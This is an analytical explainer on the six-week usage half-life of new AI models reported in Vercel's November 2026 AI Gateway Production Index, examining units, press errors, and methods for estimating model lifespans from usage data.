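# The reported six-week half-life of new AI models

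## What the November 2026 report says

Vercel is a cloud company that customers use to build and host websites and applications. It also runs the AI Gateway, a service that gives developers access to many AI labs' models through one connection and records which model handles each request. Since May 2026, Vercel has published the AI Gateway Production Index, a monthly report on these requests. In the November 2026 edition, it reported that AI models have a half-life of about six weeks, and news outlets repeated the figure in English, French and Spanish.

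A half-life is the time a quantity takes to fall by half. In Vercel's case, the quantity is how much the gateway's customers use a model. The six-week figure doesn't measure how capable a model is or how long it stays ahead of its competitors. A model can lose half its use while it is still the strongest available, because a cheaper one does the job well enough. It can also keep its users long after a stronger model appears.

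### The AI Gateway and what it counts

Developers who want models from several labs ordinarily need an account, a connection and a bill for each lab, but with the gateway they need only one account. Vercel offers more than 400 models through a single key (the password a program uses to identify itself) at the labs' list prices, according to its product page, *The AI Gateway for developers*. Developers name the model in each request, so changing models is what Vercel calls a one-line edit. The gateway also works with coding agents, programs that write and run code for a developer, and some of these agents let the developer change models mid-session. Easy switching is a large part of what Vercel sells, and its chief executive, posting as @rauchg, has told developers that their best play is to minimize switching costs. A finding that customers switch often therefore also serves as advertising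 for the gateway.

The gateway's customers build software, and in April 2026 consumer applications produced 63% of the tokens. By type of product, personal assistants accounted for 40%, coding agents for 20%, back-office agents for 15% and tools that generate apps for 11%. These figures come from the first edition, Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covered seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. The most popular applications that had agreed to appear on Vercel's public ranking that spring included Poke, an assistant that works inside messaging apps, and Cline, a coding tool. The French technology site Clubic reported that by November the gateway was carrying more than 100 trillion tokens a month. The records exclude developers who connect to a lab directly and people who chat with a model in the lab's own app, so it is unclear how closely gateway customers resemble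 other users.

Vercel measures use in requests, tokens, spend and teams. A request is one call to a model, in which an application sends input and receives one response. A token is a word or part of a word, and is the unit in which labs count and bill the use of their models. Spend is an estimate of what that use would cost at the labs' published list prices, ignoring private discounts. Vercel applies list prices to everyone so that it can compare teams that buy through the gateway with teams that bring their own keys. A team is a customer account of any size. In the first edition, Vercel counted a team as regularly using a model if the team had sent it at least 100 requests that month.

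A statement that a model's use has halved is hard to interpret without a unit, because tokens, spend, requests and teams can give very different results. In April 2026 Google's models handled 38% of tokens and accounted for 21% of spend, while Anthropic's handled 26% of tokens and accounted for 61% of spend. Requests that ended with the model calling a tool, such as a database search, made up 22% of all requests that month but 59% of the tokens. Counts of teams are also affected by overlap, since one team can be counted under many models. Teams that sent between 1,000 and 10,000 requests a month used three models on average, and teams that sent more than 10 million used 35.

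### The claims

Plushcap's *Vercel Blog*, an index of Vercel's posts, lists a 9 November 2026 post titled "Decision models take 26% of requests; Anthropic now wins new teams 2:1". It is by Amelia Charles, who also wrote the August, September and October editions, and both findings in the title appear in press coverage of the November edition. The half-life is not in the title, but reporters picked it out. Each edition's monthly figures stop at the end of the previous month, so the November edition's run through October. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the August edition, used data through July. An edition can also include newer numbers on recent launches. The September edition had figures for 4 to 16 September, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

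TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* and Clubic carried most of the detail on how long models last. Clubic translated several of Vercel's sentences into French.

| Claim | Unit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A typical model peaks within four weeks of launch | None given | TechRadar; Clubic has "within the month" |
| A model's half-life is about six weeks | None given | TechRadar, Clubic |
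| Models under two months old took over half of language-model requests, against under three in ten before | Requests | Clubic |
| Within a month of a model's peak, three in four of the teams using it had moved to another | Teams | Clubic |
| Four in five moved to a newer model, and six in ten to another lab | Teams | Clubic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in October, with just over 14% | Spend | TechRadar |

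The six-week half-life is the best-known of these claims and the vaguest. Neither outlet reports which unit Vercel used for the half-life, or when the six weeks begin. If they begin at release, a model whose use peaks in its fourth week loses half of that use in about two weeks. If they begin at the peak, the same model is about ten weeks old when its use has halved.

The claim about requests is easier to interpret because it has a unit and a comparison. Vercel keeps each model's release date in the gateway's catalog, so it can work out how old a model was when it handled a request. The sentence that Clubic translates compares the new figure with an earlier one but gives no date for the earlier one. TechRadar describes a breakdown of young models into three age bands (up to 14 days, 15 to 30 days and 31 to 60 days) and a trend towards early adoption from June 2026 onward. The earlier figure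 may therefore date from late spring or early summer, but neither account confirms this.

It is unclear from the press accounts whether Vercel counts decision models as language models. Decision models classify, score or choose among set options instead of writing text, and they took about a quarter of requests in October. One of them, TypeSafe AI's Jev, was still new then, since Vercel published a post about its record launch on 18 September. TechCentral.ie reported that Jev reached almost 13% of paying teams within 24 hours of its introduction, more than twice the reach of any earlier model in the same time. If Vercel's count includes decision models, some of the shift towards young models could come from teams adding a new kind of product alongside the models they already had. If it excludes them, the shift is stronger evidence that teams are replacing older models.

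If 100 teams use a typical model at its peak, the report's figures imply that 75 of them will have moved to another model a month later. If the "four in five" and the "six in ten" both describe those 75, which is the natural reading of Clubic's translation, then 60 teams will have gone to a newer model and 15 to one that was no newer, perhaps because it was cheaper or faster. Of the same 75, 45 will have left for a competitor and 30 will have taken another model from the same lab. Including the 25 that never moved, 55 of the original 100 teams will still be with the lab they started with, though only 25 will still be using the same model.

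The significance of the three-quarters figure depends on what Vercel counts as moving. A team that runs a dozen models seldom drops one overnight. It may send most of its work to a new model and leave a few routine jobs on the old one. Whether that counts as moving depends on a threshold. The first edition used 100 requests a month, but neither press account mentions a threshold for November. The figure also counts a hobby project the same as a company that sends millions of requests.

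### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and October was its first full month on the gateway. TechRadar reports that it took just over 14% of that month's spend, more than any other model. Clubic puts Anthropic's share of all spend at about 32%. Opus 5.5 therefore accounted for more than two-fifths of the spend on Anthropic's models when it was less than six weeks old, which fits the claim that models peak quickly.

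The Opus 5.5 example covers only the rise in the model's use, so it cannot illustrate the half-life. The 14% figure is for October, which ended 39 days after the launch, just short of six weeks. Opus 5.5 may well have peaked by then, but the figure does not cover its use after that month.

The 14% is the model's share of all spending on the gateway. Opus 5, an earlier model in the same line, had a larger share in August, 22.5%, according to TechCentral.ie. But customers didn't necessarily spend less on the October leader. Total spending on the gateway grew by 37% in July alone, and with growth near that rate, a model's share can fall while spending on it rises.

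Opus 5.5 ranked fourth among paid models by breadth of use. TechRadar lists the most widely used as Sonnet 5.5 at 26%, Haiku 5.5 at 22%, Haiku 4.5 at 20% and Opus 5.5 at 18%, all from Anthropic. These percentages appear to be shares of teams, and they overlap because many teams use several models. A fifth of teams were still using Haiku 4.5, even though Haiku 5.5 had been released. The six-week half-life is a typical figure, so it allows for exceptions of that size.

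Claude Fable 5 is a better example of a decline. It was Anthropic's most capable model in the late summer, according to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*, and its share of spend dropped from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August. Nine in ten of the teams that had been using it cut back. The most common replacement was Opus 5, a less capable Anthropic model that cost about half as much per token. A fall in use is therefore poor evidence that a model has been overtaken in capability.

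### What changed in the retelling

TechRadar's bullet-point summary correctly reports the first claim, that a typical model's use peaks within four weeks of its launch. But the article's opening sentence describes teams as "sticking with a new model for an average of four weeks" before they switch. A model's time to peak is the time from its release to its highest total use across all teams, which doesn't determine how long the average team stays with it. If 100 teams adopt a model in the four weeks after its release, no team adopts it later, and each stays for half a year, use peaks at four weeks but the average stay is 26 weeks. Infobae, an Argentine news site, repeated the four-week stay in Spanish without the correct bullet point.

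Both outlets also misdescribe the half-life. They write that interest in a model and use of it decrease once the six weeks are over. The decline starts at the peak, which Vercel says comes within four weeks, and use has already fallen by half when the half-life ends.

Some smaller errors also come from confusing or omitting units. Infobae calls Opus 5.5 the most used model in October, citing its 14% of spend, but a paragraph later lists three other models with wider use. TechRadar writes that by September almost 17% "were using" models less than two weeks old, without saying 17% of what, and Infobae makes this 17% of users. A share of requests seems more likely, since TechRadar's age bands stop at 60 days, the same limit as in the claim that over half of requests went to models under two months old. Clubic puts decision models at almost a third of requests, while Vercel's title gives 26%.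 The two figures may be based on different totals, for instance all requests in one case and only text-related requests in the other, or Clubic may have rounded generously.

The most important retelling is the claim in some headlines that the half-life had shrunk to a month and a half. That requires an earlier, longer half-life, and TechRadar, Clubic and Infobae don't give one. TechRadar does open by saying that teams are spending less time with new models, and in September the same writer had reported that models were becoming outdated faster than ever. His evidence then was that most tokens went to models less than four months old. The November claim is about requests and uses a two-month limit, so comparing the two doesn't show a trend.

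The only claim about how long models last that compares two dates is that models under two months old went from under three in ten language-model requests to over half. That share can rise even when models lose users no faster than before, if labs release several popular models close together, as they had just done. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the gateway in the first three days of September, and Opus 5.5 followed on the 22nd. All three were still under two months old for nearly all of October.

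## How to calculate a model's half-life

Anyone with a daily record of a model's use can calculate its half-life. The result depends on which quantity they count, whether they use its absolute level or its share of the whole service, which date they start from, and how they treat models whose use is still rising. The same records can give a half-life of two weeks or six weeks, depending on these choices.

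### Teams, requests, tokens or spend

Teams are the natural unit for measuring loyalty, because each customer counts once however much it buys. Requests come closest to a count of tasks. Tokens measure how much text a model processes, which matters to whoever supplies the computing power. Spend shows where the money goes, but Vercel calculates it at list prices, so if a lab halves its price, the spend on its model also halves, even if customers use it just as much.

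A model's share of tokens can differ sharply from its share of requests when a new model works differently from the old one. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 for long, multi-step tasks. It used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026). If an application split its requests evenly between the two models and that ratio held, K2.5 would account for only about 8% of the tokens.

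Teams and tokens can also rise at different speeds. After another Chinese lab, Z.ai, made GLM 5.2 available to developers on 16 June, the model's daily token volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) shows that its customer count grew much faster than its token use over the same period, probably because teams try a new model on small jobs before they give it heavy work. If so, the number of teams using a model will tend to peak before its token volume does, and a half-life measured from the peak will start on a different date for each.

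Claude Fable 5 is an extreme case. Anthropic released it on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June to comply with a US export-control directive, and restored it on 1 July. Vercel reported that daily volume then returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but that nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had never used it before. A chart of tokens would show a full recovery, so detecting this turnover requires tracking individual teams.

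The headlines are about how long customers keep a model, and counting teams is the best way to measure that. But this requires a rule for deciding when a team has left.

### What counts as moving to another model

A team might send 60% of its tokens to model A and 40% to model B in one month, then 30% to A and 70% to B in the next. The team is still a user of A if any use counts, but it has moved to B if only its main model counts.

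Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) reports both "Reach", the share of teams that use a model, and "Preference", the share whose primary model it is, judged by tokens. In mid-November 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a reach of 10.2% and a preference of 3.7%, so nearly two-thirds of the teams that used it sent more tokens to another model. If Haiku 4.5 was once those teams' main model, they would count as having left it under preference but not under reach.

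The result of a rule based on the size of the change depends on the threshold. For the August edition, Vercel looked at the thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July. Three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Three in four is also the November figure for teams that moved on after a model's peak, but changing a tenth of the mix is a much weaker event, because a team can do that and keep every model it had. Likewise, the nine in ten teams that cut back on Fable 5 in August had not necessarily dropped it.

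Counts from different publications can also differ for reasons unrelated to customers' behavior. Opus 5.5 had 18% of teams in the October figures that TechRadar took from the November edition, but 9.6% on the leaderboard about two weeks after the end of October. The two counts probably cover different sets of teams or different lengths of time, because the figures for Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 also differ, by 30% to 49%, and it is unlikely that four models, old and new, all lost that much of their reach in two weeks. A count over a whole month, for instance, includes teams that used a model once, and most of those would be missing from a count for a single day.

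### Absolute use or share of use

Absolute use shows whether customers are giving a model less work. Share of use shows whether the model is keeping its place among its competitors, and this measure removes swings that affect the whole service, such as quiet weekends. But on a fast-growing service, a model's share can fall by half even if its customers use it as much as before.

Suppose that a model's use stays constant while the total grows by a fraction g each month. After n months its share is the original share divided by (1 + g)^n. The share has halved when (1 + g)^n equals 2, so

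n = log 2 / log(1 + g)

The gateway's token volume grew 59% in July 2026. At that rate, a model with constant use loses half its share in 1.5 months. At June's rate of 29%, it takes 2.7 months. Spend grew more slowly in July, so the same model would keep its share of spend for longer.

| Month and unit | Growth of the whole gateway | Months for a constant-use model to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
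| June 2026, tokens | 29% | 2.7 |
| June 2026, spend | 27% | 2.9 |
| July 2026, tokens | 59% | 1.5 |
| July 2026, spend | 37% | 2.2 |

One and a half months is about six and a half weeks, close to the figure in the headlines. The match may be a coincidence, since July was an exceptional month and the November edition covers later data. Still, the growth of the service alone can produce a half-life of about six weeks in a model's share of tokens.

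Google's models show the size of the effect in real data, though for a whole lab rather than one model. Their share of tokens fell from 24.0% in June to 10.7% in July. Total tokens grew by 59%, so Google's absolute volume in July was 10.7/24.0 × 1.59, or 71%, of its June level. If both declines continued at these rates, the half-life would be just under four weeks for Google's share and almost nine weeks for its absolute volume.

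The older Kimi models are a clearer example of growth without displacement. By the last week of July, K3 was processing 82% of all Kimi tokens, so the older models' share had fallen from 100% to 18% in about two weeks. But their volume had fallen only slightly, and Vercel concluded that the demand for K3 was new and had not come from the older models. Someone who measured only shares within the Kimi family would calculate a very short half-life for K2.5 and might infer that its users had switched.

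It is possible to convert one kind of half-life into the other if the growth of the service is known. When a model's use falls exponentially and the total grows exponentially, the two rates add up:

1 / (half-life of share) = 1 / (half-life of absolute use) + 1 / (doubling time of the service)

At June's growth rate, the gateway's token volume doubles in about twelve weeks, so a six-week half-life of share would mean a twelve-week half-life of absolute use. At July's rate, the volume doubles in six and a half weeks, and absolute use would take well over a year to halve. When the doubling time and the half-life of share are this close, a small change in either greatly changes the result, so an exact figure would mean little. But the two results differ enough that any claim of a six-week half-life needs to specify whether it refers to share or absolute use.

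Vercel's *AI Gateway Leaderboards* (2026) offers free daily data on leading models' shares of requests, tokens and spend since 1 October 2025, but not absolute volumes. Outsiders therefore have to start from shares and adjust them using the monthly growth rates in the Production Index. If May's token volume is 100, then June's is 129 and July's is 205. Multiplying a model's token share in each month by that month's number puts its use on a common scale. The results are only monthly, which is coarse for measuring a half-life that may be six weeks. The export also covers only the top models, so a model whose use falls far enough may drop out of the data.

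### Launch or peak

Once a model's use is falling, the simplest description of the decline is exponential. In every equal stretch of time, the model loses the same fraction of whatever use it has left:

U(t) = U0 × 2^(−t/T)

A model's use after a time t is U(t) = U0 × 2^(−t/T), where U0 is the use on the starting date and T is the half-life. If T is six weeks, 63% of the original use remains after four weeks, 25% after twelve and about 5% after half a year. Two measurements are enough to find T, because T = t × log 2 / log(U0/U(t)). A model whose use falls to 80% of its peak in two weeks has a half-life of about 6.2 weeks, if its use keeps falling at the same percentage rate.

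The rate at which a model loses use often won't stay constant, because some teams try a new model for a few days while others build a product on it and have little reason to switch. Suppose half of a model's use comes from teams that leave with a half-life of two weeks, and half from teams that leave with a half-life of ten weeks. Total use takes about four weeks to halve the first time and nearly seven weeks to halve again, because by then most of the teams that leave quickly have gone. The figures for twelve weeks and half a year are projections from a constant rate, so they would underestimate the use of a model that some teams keep for much longer.

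A half-life in the strict sense has to start at peak use or later, because use is normally small at launch and then rises, and 2^(−t/T) cannot rise before it falls. If a model handles 1,000 requests on its first day and 50,000 at its peak, a calculation that starts at launch sets half of U0 at 500 requests, and use may not fall to that level for a year or more.

Measuring from launch still has advantages. Every model has a public launch date, and developers can estimate in advance how old a model is likely to be when it has lost half its use. A peak is visible only in hindsight, and noise easily distorts it. For example, GLM 5.2 ranked 11th by tokens over the last week of June but got as high as seventh on single days. Measuring from one exceptional day makes the decline that follows look steeper than it was, but using a seven-day average avoids most of this problem.

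A model's launch date can be ambiguous. Fable 5's could be 9 June, when it first became available on the gateway, or 1 July, when it returned after almost three weeks without service.

For a curve that rises and then falls, Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, offers two measures that don't require exponential decay. She developed them to study how long scientists keep using language models, but wrote the definitions to work with any consistent record of use. Let u(τ) be the use of a model at age τ, counted from its release:

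- Time to peak, τ*, is the age at which u(τ) is highest.
- Lifespan, ℓ(θ), is the length of the unbroken period around the peak in which use is at least a fraction θ of its highest value. If that period runs from age τ⁻ to age τ⁺, then ℓ(θ) = τ⁺ − τ⁻. Trišović sets θ to 0.5, so the lifespan is the time that use stays at or above half its peak.

Suppose a model's use climbs in a straight line from zero at launch to a peak at four weeks, then halves every two weeks. Its half-life measured from the peak is two weeks. Its lifespan, from half the peak on the way up at week two to half the peak on the way down at week six, is four weeks. The time from launch until use falls to half its peak is six weeks. A reader who sees one of these numbers without a definition can easily mistake it for another.

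Time to peak is the less reliable of Trišović's two measures when use levels off instead of peaking sharply. Two days after GPT-6 Astra reached the gateway, it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models. Its share then moved between 28% and 39%, TechCentral.ie reported. The highest day could fall almost anywhere in such a stretch, so a small fluctuation could change the time to peak from days to weeks. The same fluctuation would have much less effect on the date when the share dropped below half its maximum.

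The lifespan must also be unbroken. If Fable 5's use peaked in July, its lifespan starts no earlier than 1 July, because use was zero during the suspension. The four days in June do not count, however heavy the use was.

Trišović had only yearly totals, so she fitted a parabola to each model's record and read both measures from the curve. A parabola is symmetrical, which makes it a doubtful choice for gateway data. A parabola that starts at zero on launch day and peaks at four weeks falls to half its peak at 6.8 weeks and to zero at eight. If use instead decayed exponentially after the peak, with a half-life of two weeks, a quarter of the peak use would remain at eight weeks. With daily data, an analyst can avoid assuming either shape by smoothing the record and noting the dates when it crosses half its peak.

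Both measures compare a model with its own peak. Trišović chose this approach because it treats popular and niche models alike, but it also hides how many teams use each one. A model that falls from 10,000 teams to 4,000 has ended its lifespan, while one that falls from 300 to 200 has not. If the test were whether a model kept at least 1,000 teams, the first would pass and the second would fail. Trišović acknowledges that an absolute threshold like this could lead to different conclusions.

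### Models that have not yet peaked

Some models are still gaining users, so they have no time-to-peak or half-life yet. Statisticians call such cases right-censored because the observation stops before the event happens. Other models have passed their peak but have not fallen by half, so only the end date is missing.

The simplest way to handle unfinished cases is to leave them out, as Trišović does with models that are still rising. She excludes a model if its fitted curve peaks at or after the last observed age, or if the curve has no peak of the right shape. This leaves 57 of her 62 models. She says the resulting lifespans should be read as lower bounds, because longer-lived models are more likely to be unfinished when the data end.

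A small example shows the bias. Suppose that ten models came out on the same day ten weeks ago. Five have dropped to half their peak use, after 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 weeks, and five have not. Those that dropped took six weeks on average. But it took eight weeks for half of the ten models to drop that far, so the typical time for the whole group is at least eight weeks.

This bias grows as the observation period gets shorter, which makes it a particular risk for a monthly report on recent launches. Opus 5.5 was less than six weeks old when the November edition's data ended, so a calculation of the time from launch to half-peak use could include it only if its use had fallen unusually fast.

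One remedy is to include only models observed for long enough. Trišović required at least three years of recorded use. The gateway's complete daily data begin in October 2025, so its minimum would have to be in weeks. With a twelve-week minimum, a calculation ending on 31 October would leave out every model released after 8 August, including Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. That reduces the bias but excludes the newest models, which the headlines were about.

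Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for trials that end while some patients are still alive, discards less data. A model that has not fallen to half its peak stays in the calculation until the last day it was observed, then leaves without being counted as having fallen. In the example above, this gives a half-life of eight weeks instead of six. The method still needs a peak to measure from, and a recent peak is always provisional. At the end of June, Fable 5 seemed to have peaked and fallen to zero within a month of release, but in July it returned to its earlier volume.

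The next step is to combine many models into a "typical" one, which can be done in more than one way. Trišović distinguishes the peak of a curve fitted to a whole group of models from the peaks of the individual models. The choice of method also affects half-lives. If one model has a half-life of two weeks and another has a half-life of ten, the average is six weeks, but if both start from the same level of use, their combined use halves in about four weeks.

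### Reconstructing the six weeks

Press accounts of the November edition give three figures that should be consistent: a model peaks within four weeks of launch, three in four teams leave within a month of the peak, and the half-life is about six weeks. The second figure comes from Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. The calculation below is a reconstruction from these figures, not Vercel's stated method.

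If three-quarters of the teams leave within a month, the number remaining has halved twice, which gives a half-life of about two weeks. If use peaks four weeks after launch, it falls to half its peak at about six weeks. On this reading, the reported "half-life" is the age at which a typical model's use has fallen to half its peak.

If Vercel instead counted the six weeks from the peak, the decay formula leaves about 60% of the use after a month, not 25%. Counting from launch therefore fits the reported numbers better, but that reading depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

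The calculation assumes that no new teams arrive after the peak. The three-in-four figure covers only teams that were using a model at its peak, but total use also includes teams that adopt it later. If 100 teams use a model at its peak, and 75 leave and 35 others join during the next month, 60 teams are using it at the end, which matches a six-week half-life from the peak. That many late adopters is a lot for a model in decline, but possible on a service that is growing fast.

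It also assumes that teams that "moved" stopped using the old model. If Vercel counted a team as having moved once its main model changed, many of the 75 could still be sending some requests to the old one. The number of teams using the old model would then fall more slowly than the three-in-four figure implies, which again makes six weeks from the peak more plausible.

The result also depends on when use peaks, and "within four weeks" is only an upper limit. If a typical model peaks after two weeks, the same arithmetic puts half-peak use at four weeks after launch, not the reported six. The reconstruction also treats all three figures as counts of teams, although the press accounts give that unit only for the three-in-four figure.

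Not every model can keep a two-week half-life for long. At that rate, a model would have less than 1% of its peak number of teams after fifteen weeks. Haiku 4.5 was on the gateway in July, and a tenth of teams were still using it in mid-November, so it must have declined much more slowly or peaked late. The two-week figure may apply only to the first month after the peak, when teams that were just trying the model leave.

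The press accounts give too little detail to check the reconstruction against Vercel's method, and the notes in the July and August editions define volume and spend but not a half-life. The leaderboard data allow a partial test. For each model released since October 2025 whose share has clearly peaked, an analyst could measure the time from launch to half-peak share and from peak to half-peak share, then see which is typically near six weeks. A result near six weeks from launch would support the reconstruction, but only for shares of requests, tokens or spend. For teams, Vercel charts reach and preference from mid-August to mid-November, which covers at most about ten weeks after the September launches.

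## How to tell whether the half-life has shrunk

To show that the half-life has shrunk, an analyst needs to measure it the same way at two dates. Vercel published seven editions of the Production Index from May to November 2026, and the November edition is the only one known to include a half-life. The earlier editions have other figures on the age of the models in use. An analyst could convert those into half-lives, but the results depend heavily on how fast the gateway is growing and how evenly labs launch their models.

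### Model age in the seven editions

In the first three editions, Vercel described how quickly a new model replaces older ones in its family. In May, Vercel reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had taken over most of the Sonnet family's tokens by its first full month. The June edition, *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), described a much slower replacement. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May at a higher price than 3.0 Flash, and the older model still had 90% of the family's tokens at the end of the month. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, had gained 30% of its family's use as soon as it launched in February. The July edition, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), described the fastest replacement, in which GLM 5.2 took over most of its predecessors' use in about two weeks.

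These cases don't show a steady acceleration, because the slowest launch came between faster ones. Vercel attributed its slowness to price. The cases also leave out any team that moves to a different model family, since that team is no longer counted on either side of the comparison.

Figures for the whole gateway start with the August edition.

| Edition | Data through | Finding on model age | Unit |
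|---|---|---|---|
| May | April | Sonnet 4.6 had most of its family's use by its first full month | Tokens within a family |
| June | May | Gemini 3.5 Flash had 7% of its family's use at the end of its launch month | Tokens within a family |
| July | June | GLM 5.2 took 76% of its family's June use | Tokens within a family |
| August | July | 81% of use was on models absent from the gateway six months earlier | All tokens |
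| September | August | Most use was on models available for less than four months | Tokens |
| October | September | None in press coverage | None |
| November | October | Over half of use was on models under two months old, up from under three in ten | Language-model requests |

As the last column shows, the findings from August to November can't be read as a simple series. The models in use look younger when measured by tokens than by requests, because some new models, like Kimi K3, use more tokens per request. The age limit also changes each time, from six months to four to two. The September finding is itself uncertain, because TechRadar gives four months in its summary and three in its text, where it writes about token spend. A model that was absent from the gateway six months earlier could also be more than six months old, since Vercel may have added it long after its release.

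Vercel also revises its past figures. In the June and July editions, it warned that earlier months may change as data completes, and in August it changed the reason to updates in methodology. The reported share of tokens on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, differs between editions. Vercel put the share for April at 11% in the July edition, but TechCentral.ie reported 13% for April from the September edition. TechRadar reported 10% for December 2025 from the September edition, while Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, reported 7% for the end of that year from the October edition.

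One possible cause of the revisions is a change in how Vercel counts open-weight use. It can count only the four labs that serve their own open-weight models, or every open-weight model regardless of who serves it. A switch to the wider count could explain the increase for April but not the decrease for December. Revisions of two or three points are too small to turn three in ten into a half, but they are a reason to compare figures within one edition, where Vercel presumably calculated both the same way.

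### From the mix of ages to a half-life

If customers replace models quickly, most use will be on young models. Suppose that labs launch models at a steady rate, that every model starts with the same use, and that its use then falls exponentially with half-life T. A model of age x still has 2^(−x/T) of its original use. Adding up the use of all models younger than a, and dividing by the use of all models, gives

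share of use on models younger than a = 1 − 2^(−a/T)

Solving for the half-life gives

T = −a × log 2 / log(1 − share)

The November edition's earlier figure, under three in ten for models less than two months old, implies a half-life of more than about 17 weeks. The later figure, over half, implies less than about nine weeks. If the assumptions held at both dates, the half-life roughly halved. July's figure of 81% at six months implies about 11 weeks, but that is for tokens. The September edition's "most" at four months implies less than about 17 weeks, which is too loose a limit to show whether the half-life shrank.

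The formula also provides a check on the six-week figure. With a half-life of six weeks from launch, 63% of use would be on models under two months old, which is rather more than "over half" suggests. But models take time to reach their peak. If use rises in a straight line for four weeks and then halves every six weeks, the share is about 53%, and if it instead halves every two weeks after the peak, the share is 88%.

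The age mix fits a half-life of six weeks from the peak better than it fits the reconstruction in the previous section, in which use halves about two weeks after the peak. The two-week version could still be right if some models hardly decline at all, but about two-fifths of requests would have to go to such models to bring 88% down to 53%. That is a large share, though established models like Haiku 4.5 do keep many of their users.

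### Growth can make the models in use look younger

The calculation so far assumes that the mix of model ages changes only because models lose use. But the gateway's token volume doubled between May and July. If a service's total volume doubles in two months and the volume on its older models stays the same, models less than two months old must account for half of the new total.

The same arithmetic gives 35% for June, because token volume grew by about 55% from April to June. Growth alone could therefore have raised the share on young models from 35% in June to 51% in July, even if the older models' total token use didn't fall. These figures are illustrative, because some of the growth probably went to older models, and Vercel reports growth in tokens but not in requests. Still, this increase equals a large part of the increase in the November edition.

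To include growth in the formula, suppose that new models attract use in proportion to the size of the gateway when they launch. Older models then started from a smaller base, and the formula becomes

share of use on models younger than a = 1 − e^(−(g + λ)a)

Here λ is the decay rate of a model's absolute use, or ln 2 / T, where T is the half-life in months, and g is the growth rate of the service. Token use grew at 29% a month in June, so g is ln 1.29, or 0.255. If half of use is on models under two months old, g + λ is ln 2 / 2, or 0.347. Then λ is 0.092, and the half-life is about seven and a half months.

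| Finding | Half-life with no growth | Half-life of absolute use with 29% monthly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on models under two months old (requests) | 17 weeks | None, because older models gain use |
| 50% on models under two months old (requests) | 9 weeks | 7.5 months |
| 81% on models under six months old (tokens) | 11 weeks | About 2.5 years |

On a growing service, the middle column gives the half-life of a model's share of use. The bottom-right figure is very sensitive to the growth rate. With growth of 25% a month, it would be 13 months instead of two and a half years.

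If the gateway grew 29% a month before both dates, the half-life of absolute use shrank from infinite (no decline) to about seven and a half months. If growth was faster before the later date, the half-life may not have shrunk. At 41% a month, half of use would be on models under two months old even if use of older models hadn't fallen, and tokens grew much faster than that in July. To settle this, we would need to know how fast requests grew before each date.

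### Jev

One new model, Jev, could also have distorted the November figure. TypeSafe AI introduced this decision model on 15 September 2026. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de IA que no escribe texto* (2026), it reached 35% of the gateway's paid teams within two weeks, almost twice as many as Sonnet 5.5, the next most used model. Jev was less than seven weeks old at the end of October, so all its requests up to then count as use of a young model.

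If a share S of all requests went to young models and a share d went to decision models, all of them young, then the share of young models among the remaining requests is (S − d) / (1 − d). The press accounts say only that S was over half. If S was 52%, for example, and d was nearly a third, as Clubic reports, young models received about 28% of the remaining requests. That is roughly the earlier level, so the whole increase would have come from decision models.

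But the November edition's title, as Plushcap lists it, gives d as 26%. In that case, 35% of the remaining requests went to young models, and the formula without growth gives a half-life of about 14 weeks, down from 17 or more. The models would still have turned over faster, but the change would be much smaller than in the headline figures.

The calculation can be right even if Jev didn't handle all of these requests. *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Amazon and Cloudflare, among others, have since created models with the same basic design, which would be even younger than Jev. The calculation would be wrong only if Vercel's category also includes older models, such as conventional classifiers.

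All this matters only if Vercel counts decision models as language models, and the evidence suggests that it doesn't. Vercel's *TypeSafe AI's Jev now available on AI Gateway* contrasts Jev with "regular language models". Developers use Jev through a separate function, evaluate, and the documentation calls Jev an evaluation model. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) ranks paid models by how widely they are used. Sonnet 5.5 comes first with 26%, and Jev is missing, although it had already reached 35% of paid teams in September. Either Jev lost many of those teams within weeks or, more likely, the ranking excludes decision models.

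However, Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* compares Jev's first day with those of two language models, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.1. So Vercel sometimes groups Jev with language models, which makes the exclusion likely but not certain.

Even if Vercel left decision models out, they could have changed the result by replacing older language models in some jobs. Infobae reported that Vercel replaced OpenAI's Luna 5.6 with Jev in the system that checks whether its agents' commands are safe. The writer at Understanding AI replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Jev as a spam filter. If 30 of every 100 language model requests go to young models, and decision models then take over 26 of the 70 that went to older ones, the young models handle 30 of the remaining 74, and their share rises from 30% to 41%. That is an upper limit for this effect, because Jev is cheap enough that many of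 its requests are probably for jobs that no model did before.

### The autumn launches

The formula also assumes steady launches. The number of launches was roughly steady until the autumn. *Model release exhaustion*, a post on the investor Tomasz Tunguz's site, gives an average of about 20 releases a month from major labs between November 2025 and August 2026. But a count treats a minor update the same as a flagship model, and the age mix depends on how much use each launch attracts.

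In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon joined the three major September launches, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

If the half-life stayed at 17 weeks but models launched in the latest two months attracted 2.3 times the usual use, their share of all use would rise from 30% to 50%.

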